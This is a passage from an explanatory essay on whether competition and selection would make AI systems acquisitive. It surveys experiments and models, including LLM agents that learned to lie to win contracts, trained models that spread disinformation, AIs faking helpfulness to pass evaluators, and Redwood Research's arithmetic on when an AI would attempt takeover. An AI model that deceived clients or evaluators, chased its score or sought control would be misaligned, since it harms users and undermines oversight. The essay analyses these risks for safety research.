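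Selection happened through bankruptcy instead. With a fine of 500, an agent has to be right 80 percent of the time to break even, and one that is right 37 percent of the time loses an average of 215 units a round. Agents whose prompts called for careful, step-by-step work therefore lasted longer and left more copies. Where output cost money, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that wrote 160 tokens could last until the seventeenth. By the end, prompts in that market included instructions such as "You are a silent calculator".

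Accuracy also rose in the neutral version, from 38 to 67 percent, although nothing there selected for it. With only ten runs, that rise could be chance. But rewriting a prompt may also tend to make it more elaborate, and a bias of that size would account for about half of the improvement in the market with fines. Final accuracy in that market was still significantly higher than in the neutral version, though token use was not. The market that charged for output provides clearer evidence of selection, because its agents moved in the opposite direction from the neutral ones. In eight of its ten runs, all the agents in the last round descended from one of the original 20, which never happened in the neutral version.

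### Selection follows the prices

The traits that competition selects for depend on what competitors are charged for. Computing power is a resource, and agents charged for each token of output came to use about half as many, although nobody had asked them to use fewer. When tokens were free, agents used more, but so did the neutral agents, so selection may not have caused that increase.

Competition can also change traits that nobody pays for. In the market that charged for output, accuracy had no effect on an agent's earnings or costs, yet it collapsed. Token use and accuracy were correlated at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, because the model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps. Biologists call such traits correlated, and selection on one also changes the other. A company that kept copying its cheapest agents without checking their answers could end up with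 agents that did no useful work. Acquisitiveness might spread in the same way if it tended to accompany a trait that customers reward, such as persistence, but the experiment did not test this.

Pilgrim and colleagues write that the terse agents resemble the selfish AI systems Hendrycks describes. The agents fit his broad definition of selfishness, since they collected a fee for useless answers. But they used less computing power than any of the other agents, so they were close to the opposite of acquisitive.

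A market that charged for both errors and output could favour either thorough or terse agents, depending on the prices. On average in the last round, a thorough agent writes 443 tokens and is wrong 6 percent of the time, while a terse one writes 160 tokens and is wrong 90 percent of the time. At one unit per token and a fine of 500 per error, the thorough agent pays 473 units a round and the terse one 610. With a fine of 200, they pay 455 and 340. The terse agent pays less when the fine is below about 337. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing mixed prices as a next step.

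The agents also had nothing to hoard, and they could not trade, take anything from one another or spend what they earned. All of them used the same model for the same kind of task. A more direct test of acquisitiveness would let agents claim spare computing time that helped on only a few tasks, and would vary the price of that time.

### Helping people as insurance

Competition can also favour agents that give resources away. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model competition among lineages, each consisting of AI instances that share weights and infrastructure. They call an instance's behaviour self-directed if it puts everything it earns into making more instances, and aligned if it spends part of its earnings on a service to people. Self-directed behaviour is closer to acquisitiveness. Each lineage has an inherited probability of helping, and its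 instances do not plan.

Helping people can spread among AI lineages only if it brings the helpers something that other lineages don't get. If one lineage makes people richer and they buy more AI of every kind, its competitors gain just as much without helping. So dependence on people is not enough to make machines treat them kindly, though Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that it would be.

In the model, this advantage comes from failures that affect a whole lineage at once, such as a flaw in the shared weights or a loss of power. The instances then need someone to restore them. If people mostly restore the ones that helped, helping insures against these failures.

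Suppose that in a normal generation each self-directed instance leaves two successors, and that helping costs 10 percent of this, so a helpful instance leaves 1.8. A failure occurs in one generation out of 20. People then restore every helpful instance and none of the others, and no instance can recover without them. If a share f of a lineage's instances help, the lineage multiplies by 2 − 0.2f in a normal generation and by f after a failure. Since growth compounds, the long-run rate is the average of the logarithms:

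g = 0.95 × ln(2 − 0.2f) + 0.05 × ln(f)

| Share of instances that help | Growth in a normal generation | Growth after a failure | Simple average | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 2.00 | × 0 | 1.90 | Dies out at the first failure |
| 10% | × 1.98 | × 0.1 | 1.89 | × 1.71 |
| 50% | × 1.90 | × 0.5 | 1.83 | × 1.78 |
| 100% | × 1.80 | × 1 | 1.76 | × 1.75 |

The lineage with the highest simple average dies out. The best share of instances to have helping is the chance of a failure divided by what an instance gives up by helping, here 0.05/0.10, or one half. Over 20 generations with one failure, a lineage in which half of the instances help grows about 40 percent more than one in which they all do. The same arithmetic favoured animals that hoarded in the earlier example of mild and hard winters, but here people provide the protection, and a lineage gets it by giving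 something up.

### When the insurance stops paying

People will sometimes restore the wrong instances, and a lineage may be able to repair itself. With both possibilities included, the best share becomes

f = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h) / (2s − 1)

- p is the probability of a failure in each generation.
- c is the cost of helping, as a share of what an instance earns.
- s is the accuracy of human targeting. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.
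- h is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it.

If the formula gives a negative number, selection favours no helping. In the example, with h at zero, the best share falls from 50 percent under perfect targeting to 38 percent when s is 0.9, 18 percent when s is 0.8, and zero when s is below about 0.74. Even if people target perfectly, helping disappears once self-repair, h, reaches about 0.53. Rarer failures make both conditions stricter. If a failure occurs only once in 50 generations, targeting must be more than about 86 percent accurate, and h must stay below about 0.20.

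Competition can push a population past these limits. A lineage that invests in its own repair does better than one that helps people as soon as self-repair gives more protection for the same resources. In the model, selection then switches abruptly from helping to self-repair. Growth in the number of AI instances can also push a population past the limits, even without new technology. If people can carry out only a fixed amount of repair, ten times as many instances means a tenth as much repair for each. A lineage with an h of 0.1 would then have an h of 1, above the limit of 0.53.

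People may also stop targeting, because finding out which systems helped takes effort, while the resulting good behaviour may benefit everyone, including those who made no effort. Lo and Zhao show that if everyone shares the benefits equally, selection among people favours those who don't make the effort.

Restricting self-directed systems is an alternative, but Lo and Zhao find that harsh restrictions can backfire when evaluators make mistakes. Suppose helping reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, faking helpfulness reduces it by 15 percent and escaping human control reduces it by 20 percent, while evaluators misjudge one system in ten. Genuine helpers grow fastest only if the penalty for being judged self-directed is between about 12 and 56 percent of a system's growth. Self-directed systems outgrow them when the penalty is lower, and fakers outgrow them when it is higher, because fakers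 always pass the evaluation while genuine helpers are sometimes misjudged.

Rewards given in normal times are more promising. If people give helpful systems enough extra resources to make up for what they lose by helping, selection in the model favours helping by every instance, even when failures are rare. If rewards are targeted with 90 percent accuracy and helping reduces an instance's earnings by 10 percent, a reward worth 12.5 percent of those earnings would be enough.

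The model's weakest assumption is probably that instances of one lineage act independently, so that half of them can help while the other half do not. Copies of one AI system may well behave alike, and if they all acted the same way in each generation, the limit on self-repair in the example would fall from 0.53 to about 0.16. Nobody has good estimates of how often failures would occur or how accurately people would target their help. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

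### Patient savers and accurate forecasters

In 1992 Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that when investors compete in a financial market and all save the same share of their wealth, the one whose bets best match the true odds eventually owns almost everything. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) works through a case with two possible events.

Suppose that 60 percent of years are wet and the rest dry. One investor knows this and puts 60 percent of her investments into an asset that pays only in wet years and 40 percent into one that pays only in dry years. Her rival thinks the odds are even and splits his money equally. After a wet year, her wealth relative to his is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2 times what it was. After a dry year it is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8 times. Over a century with 60 wet years, her relative wealth grows by a factor of

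1.2^60 × 0.8^40 ≈ 7.5

Patience can outweigh this advantage. If she reinvests 95 percent of her wealth each year and he reinvests 98 percent, his thrift multiplies his relative wealth by (0.98/0.95)^100, or about 22, over the century. He ends up with about three times as much relative to her as he started with, although his forecasts are worse. Blume and Easley combine the two influences in a survival index:

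survival index = ln β − forecast error

Here β is the discount factor, the weight an investor gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. In this example it equals the share reinvested. The forecast error measures how far an investor's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero for her and about 0.020 for him. Her index is about −0.051 and his is −0.040. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses nearly everything.

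*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) gives a fairly direct argument that competition favours accumulation. It shows that, under certain conditions, an investor's long-run survival depends only on patience and beliefs, not on what the investor enjoys about consumption or how much he dislikes risk. Wealth can therefore pass to those who spend the smallest share of it, whatever they want it for. The same calculation would apply to a program that reinvested 98 percent of its wealth by a fixed rule and did no planning.

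But the theory requires that investors can bet on every possible event, live forever and keep what they win, and that the economy does not grow too fast. Blume and Easley give an example in which some bets are unavailable, and an investor who is too optimistic saves too much and comes to dominate. The theory is also harder to apply when investors learn. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gives a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's theorems about when an investor whose rivals learn loses everything. This does not affect the example of wet and dry years, because its investors never change their beliefs.

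The result depends on investors keeping what they win, and this is the condition that matters most for AI. A trading agent's profits normally belong to its owner, who can withdraw them, so the owner's thrift determines how the fund grows. The result would apply more directly to agents that controlled their own earnings.

Competition among firms selects for something slightly different. *Optimality and natural selection in markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) finds that it favours firms that maximise profit, although the resulting markets need not match the predictions of models that assume every firm does so. Profit is what remains after costs, so a firm that bought more computing power than it could use would be at a disadvantage, much like the wordy agents that paid for every token.

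### Agents that know they are competing

The agents in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) could respond to their incentives, unlike those in the arithmetic market, which did not know about theirs. Six language models bid for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each bidder knew its own weaknesses, which the client could not see. After one session, the agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

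When GPT-5 had no guidance about honesty, its win rate rose from 6 to 48 percent after a single rewrite, and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 percent. Most of the deception therefore predated the rewrite. The agents' written reflections suggest that they planned deception as a subgoal, with Gemini 2.5 Pro explicitly choosing to deceive in 80 percent of turns.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which normally means one that rare alternatives cannot displace. Their experiment did not test this, because they did not remove losing agents or copy winning ones. It shows what capable agents learn when they know they must win a contract. It does not show that honest agents would lose. When the researchers steered agents towards honesty, Gemini won every contract, but both Gemini and another model, Kimi K2, still made more than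 five false claims per session, so neither was an honest competitor.

Training can select for winning behaviour even if a model never reasons about why it won. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to appeal to simulated customers, voters and social media users. A model wrote competing messages about the same product, candidate or news story. Another model, playing an audience of 20 different people, voted for the better message, and the researchers then trained the writer on the winner. In a second version, the writer also learned to predict the audience's comments.

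Misleading or harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The increases were often small in absolute terms. With the simpler method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent. The trained model's pitches beat the untrained model's only 50.08 percent of the time, so the extra misrepresentation brought almost no extra sales.

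The social media results were more striking, but competing for the same audience made one model less truthful and the other more so. When Qwen learned from the voters' comments, the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, and it won 57.5 percent of contests against its untrained version. Llama, trained the same way, won 52.4 percent, but its share of posts with disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. The contest rewarded appeal, which the two models evidently achieved in different ways.

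Neither experiment measured whether agents gathered more than they needed. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), an early study, came closer because its agents competed to hold the most resources. Twelve agents started with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, half of them could give some units to a partner, who received double the amount. The richest six survived into the next generation, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. The experiment ran for ten generations. The researchers told the agents to maximise their units and that only the best-performing half would survive.

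In this contest, GPT-4o agents became less generous over the generations, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous. A typical GPT-4o agent in the first generation began by giving 20 percent of its units, and one in the tenth began by giving 6 percent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 40 and 62 percent, and average wealth rose over the generations. Generosity could benefit an agent because donors saw how their partner had treated others in the previous round. An agent that gives away 20 units comes out ahead if this leads a later donor to give it just over 10 units more than it otherwise would.

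Even with Claude, cooperation developed in only three of five runs. First-generation agents gave at least 50 percent on average in those three runs and less in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation fails when initial generosity is below some threshold. That would make sense, since giving benefits an agent only if enough others reward it.

It is unclear how much of the change was due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, so the models' tendencies may have changed the populations' generosity even without competition. Repeating the experiment with survivors chosen at random, as in the neutral version of the arithmetic market, would show how much competition added.

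## What happens when planners compete

The agents in the arithmetic market could not react to competition because they did not know they had competitors. A planner that does know can change its behavior before it loses anything. Rivals may therefore give a planner additional reasons to acquire resources. Planners can also interfere with selection by copying whatever wins or by changing the conditions that determine who wins.

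### Arming because the other might

Suppose that two AI planners each have a task worth 10 to them and already have all the computing power it needs. A planner on its own would buy no more. Now suppose that each knows about the other, and that either can arm itself, which lowers its payoff by 2. An armed planner will disable an unarmed neighbour to make sure the neighbour never becomes a threat, and the neighbour then gets only 4. The table shows a planner's payoff in each case.

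| | Rival stays unarmed | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Planner stays unarmed | 10 | 4 |
| Planner arms | 8 | 8 |

If p is the probability that the rival arms, staying unarmed is worth 10 − 6p on average and arming is worth 8, so the planner arms if p is greater than one third. If each planner is confident that the other will stay unarmed, neither arms and both get 10. If each expects the other to arm, both arm and get 8, and both predictions are correct. They arm even though neither has any use for the other's resources.

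A little doubt about a rival can be enough to make peaceful planners arm. Suppose that one system in five is aggressive and always arms. That risk alone would not make a peaceful planner arm. But if it also thinks that a peaceful rival has a one in five chance of arming out of fear, the probability p that its rival arms rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.36, and it arms. A peaceful rival that can follow this reasoning will then arm as well.

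Hobbes made much the same argument about people who would be content with moderate power. Giving an AI system a goal it can complete is therefore weaker protection when the system has rivals than when it is alone. Inspection would help in this example, because both planners would rather neither armed. It would help less if safety required having more than the rival, since every purchase by one would then give the other a reason to buy.

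Planners can also react to selection before it has happened. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines a population of eudaemonic agents, who spend part of their resources on things like art, friendship and play, and fitness-maximizers, who put everything into multiplying. If the eudaemonic agents foresee that they will be outcompeted, they may give up these activities long before that happens. In the Price equation, this change would count as transmission, because the agents themselves changed and none had yet displaced another. An observer who saw only that the population had become more acquisitive could easily mistake this change for selection.

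### The colonization frontier

Competition might still remove any planner that held back. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models an extreme case in which colonists spread between stars by launching "seeds". A seed that lands at an unoccupied star grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, that each colony decides for itself, and that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star, so the first to arrive gets it. Under these assumptions, the colonists at the leading edge will eventually be those that travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, whatever the first colonists wanted.

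At that edge, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives, on average, to found another colony. Suppose a colony can launch 1,000 seeds, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of founding a colony. If each colony in a lineage reserved a tenth of its resources for something else, it would launch 900 seeds and found 0.9 new colonies on average. After 20 such steps, the lineage's expected number of colonies at the edge would be about 12 percent of its original value. The lineage could avoid this decline by travelling more slowly, but then it would fall behind.

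Even this competition doesn't favour haste at every step. Hanson finds that faster-growing colonies wait longer before launching seeds. He also expects large amounts of unused resources to remain behind the edge, so a slower lineage might be able to live on what the fastest colonists left.

The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions, especially the lack of enforceable property rights. Hanson (2008) later wrote that whether our descendants strip their surroundings or preserve them depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. His frontier is therefore an example of how selection affects planners that cannot make binding agreements.

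Bostrom distinguishes two ways eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted. They might lose their resources to fitness-maximizers and die out, or keep what they have while their share of the total shrinks. Which happens depends partly on whether resources are easier to defend than to seize. Bostrom considers both outcomes disastrous, because even in the milder one the fitness-maximizers use up resources that could have served better purposes.

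### Copying the winner's tactics

A planner that wants resources only as a means to other goals can gather them as hard as an agent that wants them for their own sake. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies this idea to competition between people and AI systems that do not share their goals. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of people of similar size could copy, or "steal", an analogous strategy and gain about as much. Christiano offers this as a working assumption for an argument about AI safety and discusses ways it could fail.

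Suppose one agent wants to build museums and another wants only to own as much as possible. They start equally rich, and each can double its wealth every ten years. If the museum builder waits a century before building, both end up 1,024 times as rich. If it instead spends 2 percent of its wealth on museums every year, it ends the century with only about 13 percent as much as the other agent. Competition penalises the museum builder for spending early, as it did among Blume and Easley's investors, but not for wanting museums.

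In such a competition, acquisitive behaviour would become common, but acquisitive final goals would not tend to replace others. The two agents would be hard to tell apart while they were competing, but once the museum builder had secured enough, it would stop gathering and start building.

The argument fails if the planner cannot use its rival's tactics, or can use them only at a greater cost. This could happen in several ways:

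- The tactic destroys what the planner wants. An agent that valued expansion itself might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A planner that wanted to do something with the galaxy could not copy this without defeating its purpose. Two planners with uses for galaxies could agree not to burn them, but an agent that only wanted to expand would gain nothing from the agreement.
- The planner refuses to use some tactics, such as lying or theft.
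- It has something fragile to protect, such as human beings.
- It spends resources on making sure that its successors share its goals, while its rival doesn't care what its own successors want.
- It has more to lose from a fight. Suppose that whoever starts a fight has a 60 percent chance of winning, and that otherwise everything is destroyed. A planner that values its rival's victory two thirds as much as its own does better to give in, which is worth 0.67 to it, than to fight, which is worth 0.6. A rival that values only its own victory will fight.
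- It cares less about the distant future, so it spends sooner.
- It makes more mistakes, or cannot understand a rival's strategy well enough to copy it.

Christiano thought that caring less about the future would give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the universe's potential value. Dai also argued that safety and competitiveness conflict, because an AI that respects its user's short-term preferences will also respect the user's mistakes, and so do worse than one that plans freely for long-term success. Christiano answered that he had in mind broader preferences than starting a car company, and that a user could tell an AI to acquire flexible influence and leave the user in control of it. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier proposals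 had concerned much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment, and suspected him of using the narrow sense to argue for safety and the broad one to argue for competitiveness. Christiano said that he had meant what users would prefer on reflection, and that the narrower methods were only steps towards building the final system.

Christiano also suggested a failure that could happen even if researchers learn how to build AI that shares people's goals. Some people may hand their resources to AI that does not share those goals, because doing so seems like a good idea at the time.

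Only the first condition in the list directly favours agents that value acquisition or expansion for its own sake. The others favour ruthlessness, patience, competence or indifference to successors' goals, which could accompany almost any final goal. But a planner's mistakes could indirectly favour an acquisitive drive, as in Samuelson and Swinkels's model of appetite. If AI systems often undervalued resources when planning, competition might favour systems that valued resources partly for their own sake.

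### Faithful copies and changed rules

Planners might avoid the problem by stopping selection. Selection needs variation, and Bostrom points out that advanced agents could prevent random copying errors almost completely. A digital mind could check several times that a copy was identical before running it. Designers could encrypt the control systems of other replicators so that almost any random change would destroy the copy.

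Bostrom does not think accurate copying would be enough. Agents could still change through learning, upgrades or new combinations of parts, and preventing all such changes might require a completely static society. Accurate copying also does nothing about fitness-maximizers that already exist, since they would be copied accurately too.

Harris gives a mathematical reason for the same caution. In his model of AI systems that design their successors, people decide how much computing power each design gets, which determines its fitness. Designs can differ greatly from their predecessors, so average fitness can fall, even towards zero. Harris then assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only produces more copies of itself. Average fitness then approaches the highest value any reachable design could have.

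Locking therefore preserves each design's goals but makes selection among designs more reliable. If one locked design doubles in each generation and another grows by half, the ratio of the first to the second increases almost 18-fold in ten generations. A planner that copies itself perfectly can be sure what its descendants will want, but not that they will keep their share. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and any adjustment to one another's behaviour, so it cannot show whether alliances could protect planners.

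Bostrom's other option is to change what selection favours. A government could tax fitness-maximizers and subsidise eudaemonic agents. Suppose the two groups are equally rich and grow at 3 and 2 percent a year. A transfer worth half a percentage point of growth would make both grow at 2.5 percent. But a neighbouring power that had no such tax and consisted almost entirely of fitness-maximizers would grow at about 3 percent. The first power's wealth relative to its neighbour's would halve about every 142 years.

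For this reason, Bostrom argues that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code that enforced itself. Without outside competitors, it could adopt policies that slowed its growth and not be overtaken.

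The argument is strongest where small differences in growth eventually decide the outcome. If defence were much easier than attack, a local power might survive indefinitely even as its share of resources shrank. The proposed remedy, a singleton, could also encourage acquisitiveness, because a planner that feared competition would have a reason to become the singleton itself and would then seek more control than any of its rivals had. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could be minimal and allow experimentation, but its founders would still need enough power to stop everyone else from leaving.

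Planners could also reach a settlement without first agreeing to a world government. Bostrom notes that a war for resources need not set all the eudaemonic agents against all the fitness-maximizers, as competition between two species might. Agents of both kinds could form alliances with each other, and advanced agents might be able to prove that their commitments were permanent. Some eudaemonic agents could then bargain for a secure place in the winning coalition. This route would involve losses and risks, and it would lead to much the same result as a world government, since the coalition would itself be a kind of singleton.

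### Learning faster than selection

Selection may also have little effect if planners adapt first. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how fast populations adjust to a change in their environment through selection alone, through learning that descendants inherit, and through a search in which agents try out variants of themselves.

In the model, one of two behaviours succeeds in each generation, and a lineage grows fastest if the share of its members choosing each behaviour matches how often that behaviour succeeds. Suppose the first behaviour used to succeed in half of generations and now succeeds in 80 percent. With selection alone, the population can adapt only if it already contains a lineage suited to the new conditions. That lineage would take about 24 generations on average to grow from 1 percent of the population to half, or about 72 if it began as one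 in a million.

Learning does not depend on rare individuals that are already well adapted. If each generation of a lineage closes a fifth of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, the lineage closes 99 percent of the original gap in 21 generations. Search shortens this further. In the most favourable version of the model, a lineage that tries one variant per generation before learning from it needs about four generations, and one that keeps the best of four variants needs about two. As the lineages learn, the one that started out better adapted loses its advantage, and selection between them weakens.

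If gathering resources is useful, capable planners may all start doing it before selection can spread the systems that began with a drive to gather. The population would become more acquisitive either way, but planners could stop as quickly as they started if gathering stopped being useful. The speeds depend on the generous assumptions that every variant moves in the right direction and that an outside evaluator always picks the best one.

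Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. More search then leads agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their measured performance improves. For example, if the evaluator judged agents by the resources they held instead of the work they did, trying more variants would produce hoarders faster. Selection on real results could eventually correct the population, but this may be slow. Lo and Zhao conclude that independent evaluation has to keep pace with AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

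### Different safeguards for different sources

Addressing a habit of gathering requires changes in training. Designers can penalize a system for taking resources it does not use, and they can include tasks in which gathering is useless. The key collector's training mazes included no such tasks. Before deployment, designers can run a devaluation test, both with and without signs that the system is being watched.

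None of this prevents other people from copying a more acquisitive system. To counter selection, Harris suggests giving AI systems computing power according to their results on well-defined tasks rather than human judgement, and limiting how much any system can gain. If people's ratings add a system's real ability to its skill at deceiving them, a system with 7 points of ability and 2 of deception beats an honest one with 8 points of ability, and one with 8 and 2 beats both. An objective test would remove the reward for deceiving human judges, though a badly chosen test could still reward gathering resources. Harris also shows that high average fitness does not prevent a catastrophe if a single bad system can cause one. Controls on copying also have to last, because in Lo and Zhao's model of coexistence, good behaviour produced by restrictions may erode once the restrictions end.

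To address planned acquisition, designers need to give an AI system goals that it can satisfy without taking over. They may not manage to give it only such goals, so *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes giving the system some of what it wants, even if nobody intended it to want those things. The paper compares such preferences to hunger. A good person can get hungry, but almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat. If an AI system wants a high score from its grader, developers can easily give it one without using the score to change the deployed model.

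To find out what would satisfy a system, developers would offer it a choice on a real task. It could take a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, or a 99 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most, with a neutral result otherwise. They would adjust the payment until the system was roughly indifferent. In deployment, they would make that payment on every task unless they caught the system undermining their control.

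Suppose the system values the best outcome that takes few resources at 1 and the neutral result at 0. If it normally gets 0.3, trying to seize control and take the best outcome is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 30 percent. If the developers promise it 0.99 and it fully trusts them, that threshold rises to 99 percent. If it thinks they are only 60 percent likely to keep their promise, the threshold falls to about 59 percent. An overconfident system might also attempt a takeover that was likely to fail.

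The proposal does not work for every preference. Developers cannot easily satisfy a system that wants unlimited resources, or one that wants reward as a means to long-term power. Satisfying only the easy preferences could make matters worse. Redwood Research gives the example of a system whose motivation is 90 percent easy to satisfy and 10 percent ambitious. Once developers satisfy the easy part, the ambitious part may determine most of what the system does, although the system could still lose what developers had given it if they caught it misbehaving.

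A system's preferences may also be hard to discover. When Redwood Research gave Claude Opus 4.6 a version of the choice, the model denied having hidden preferences of this kind, and in one of two trials it would not choose either option. A system might deny such preferences because it has none, expects disapproval, or does not believe the offer.

Satisfied systems might also work less hard. Redwood Research thinks some further training could correct this but might also make the system harder to satisfy. But a system that no longer needed to chase its score might do more honest work on problems that people cannot easily check. Redwood Research considers the method most useful for early systems that mostly want to help but cut corners to score well, and does not expect it to restrain AI systems vastly more powerful than humanity.

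A system that has everything it wants may still arm itself if it fears that a rival will take what it has. And if satisfied systems worked less hard, customers might replace them with unsatisfied ones, unless the people who decide which systems to copy also valued the satisfied systems' safety.
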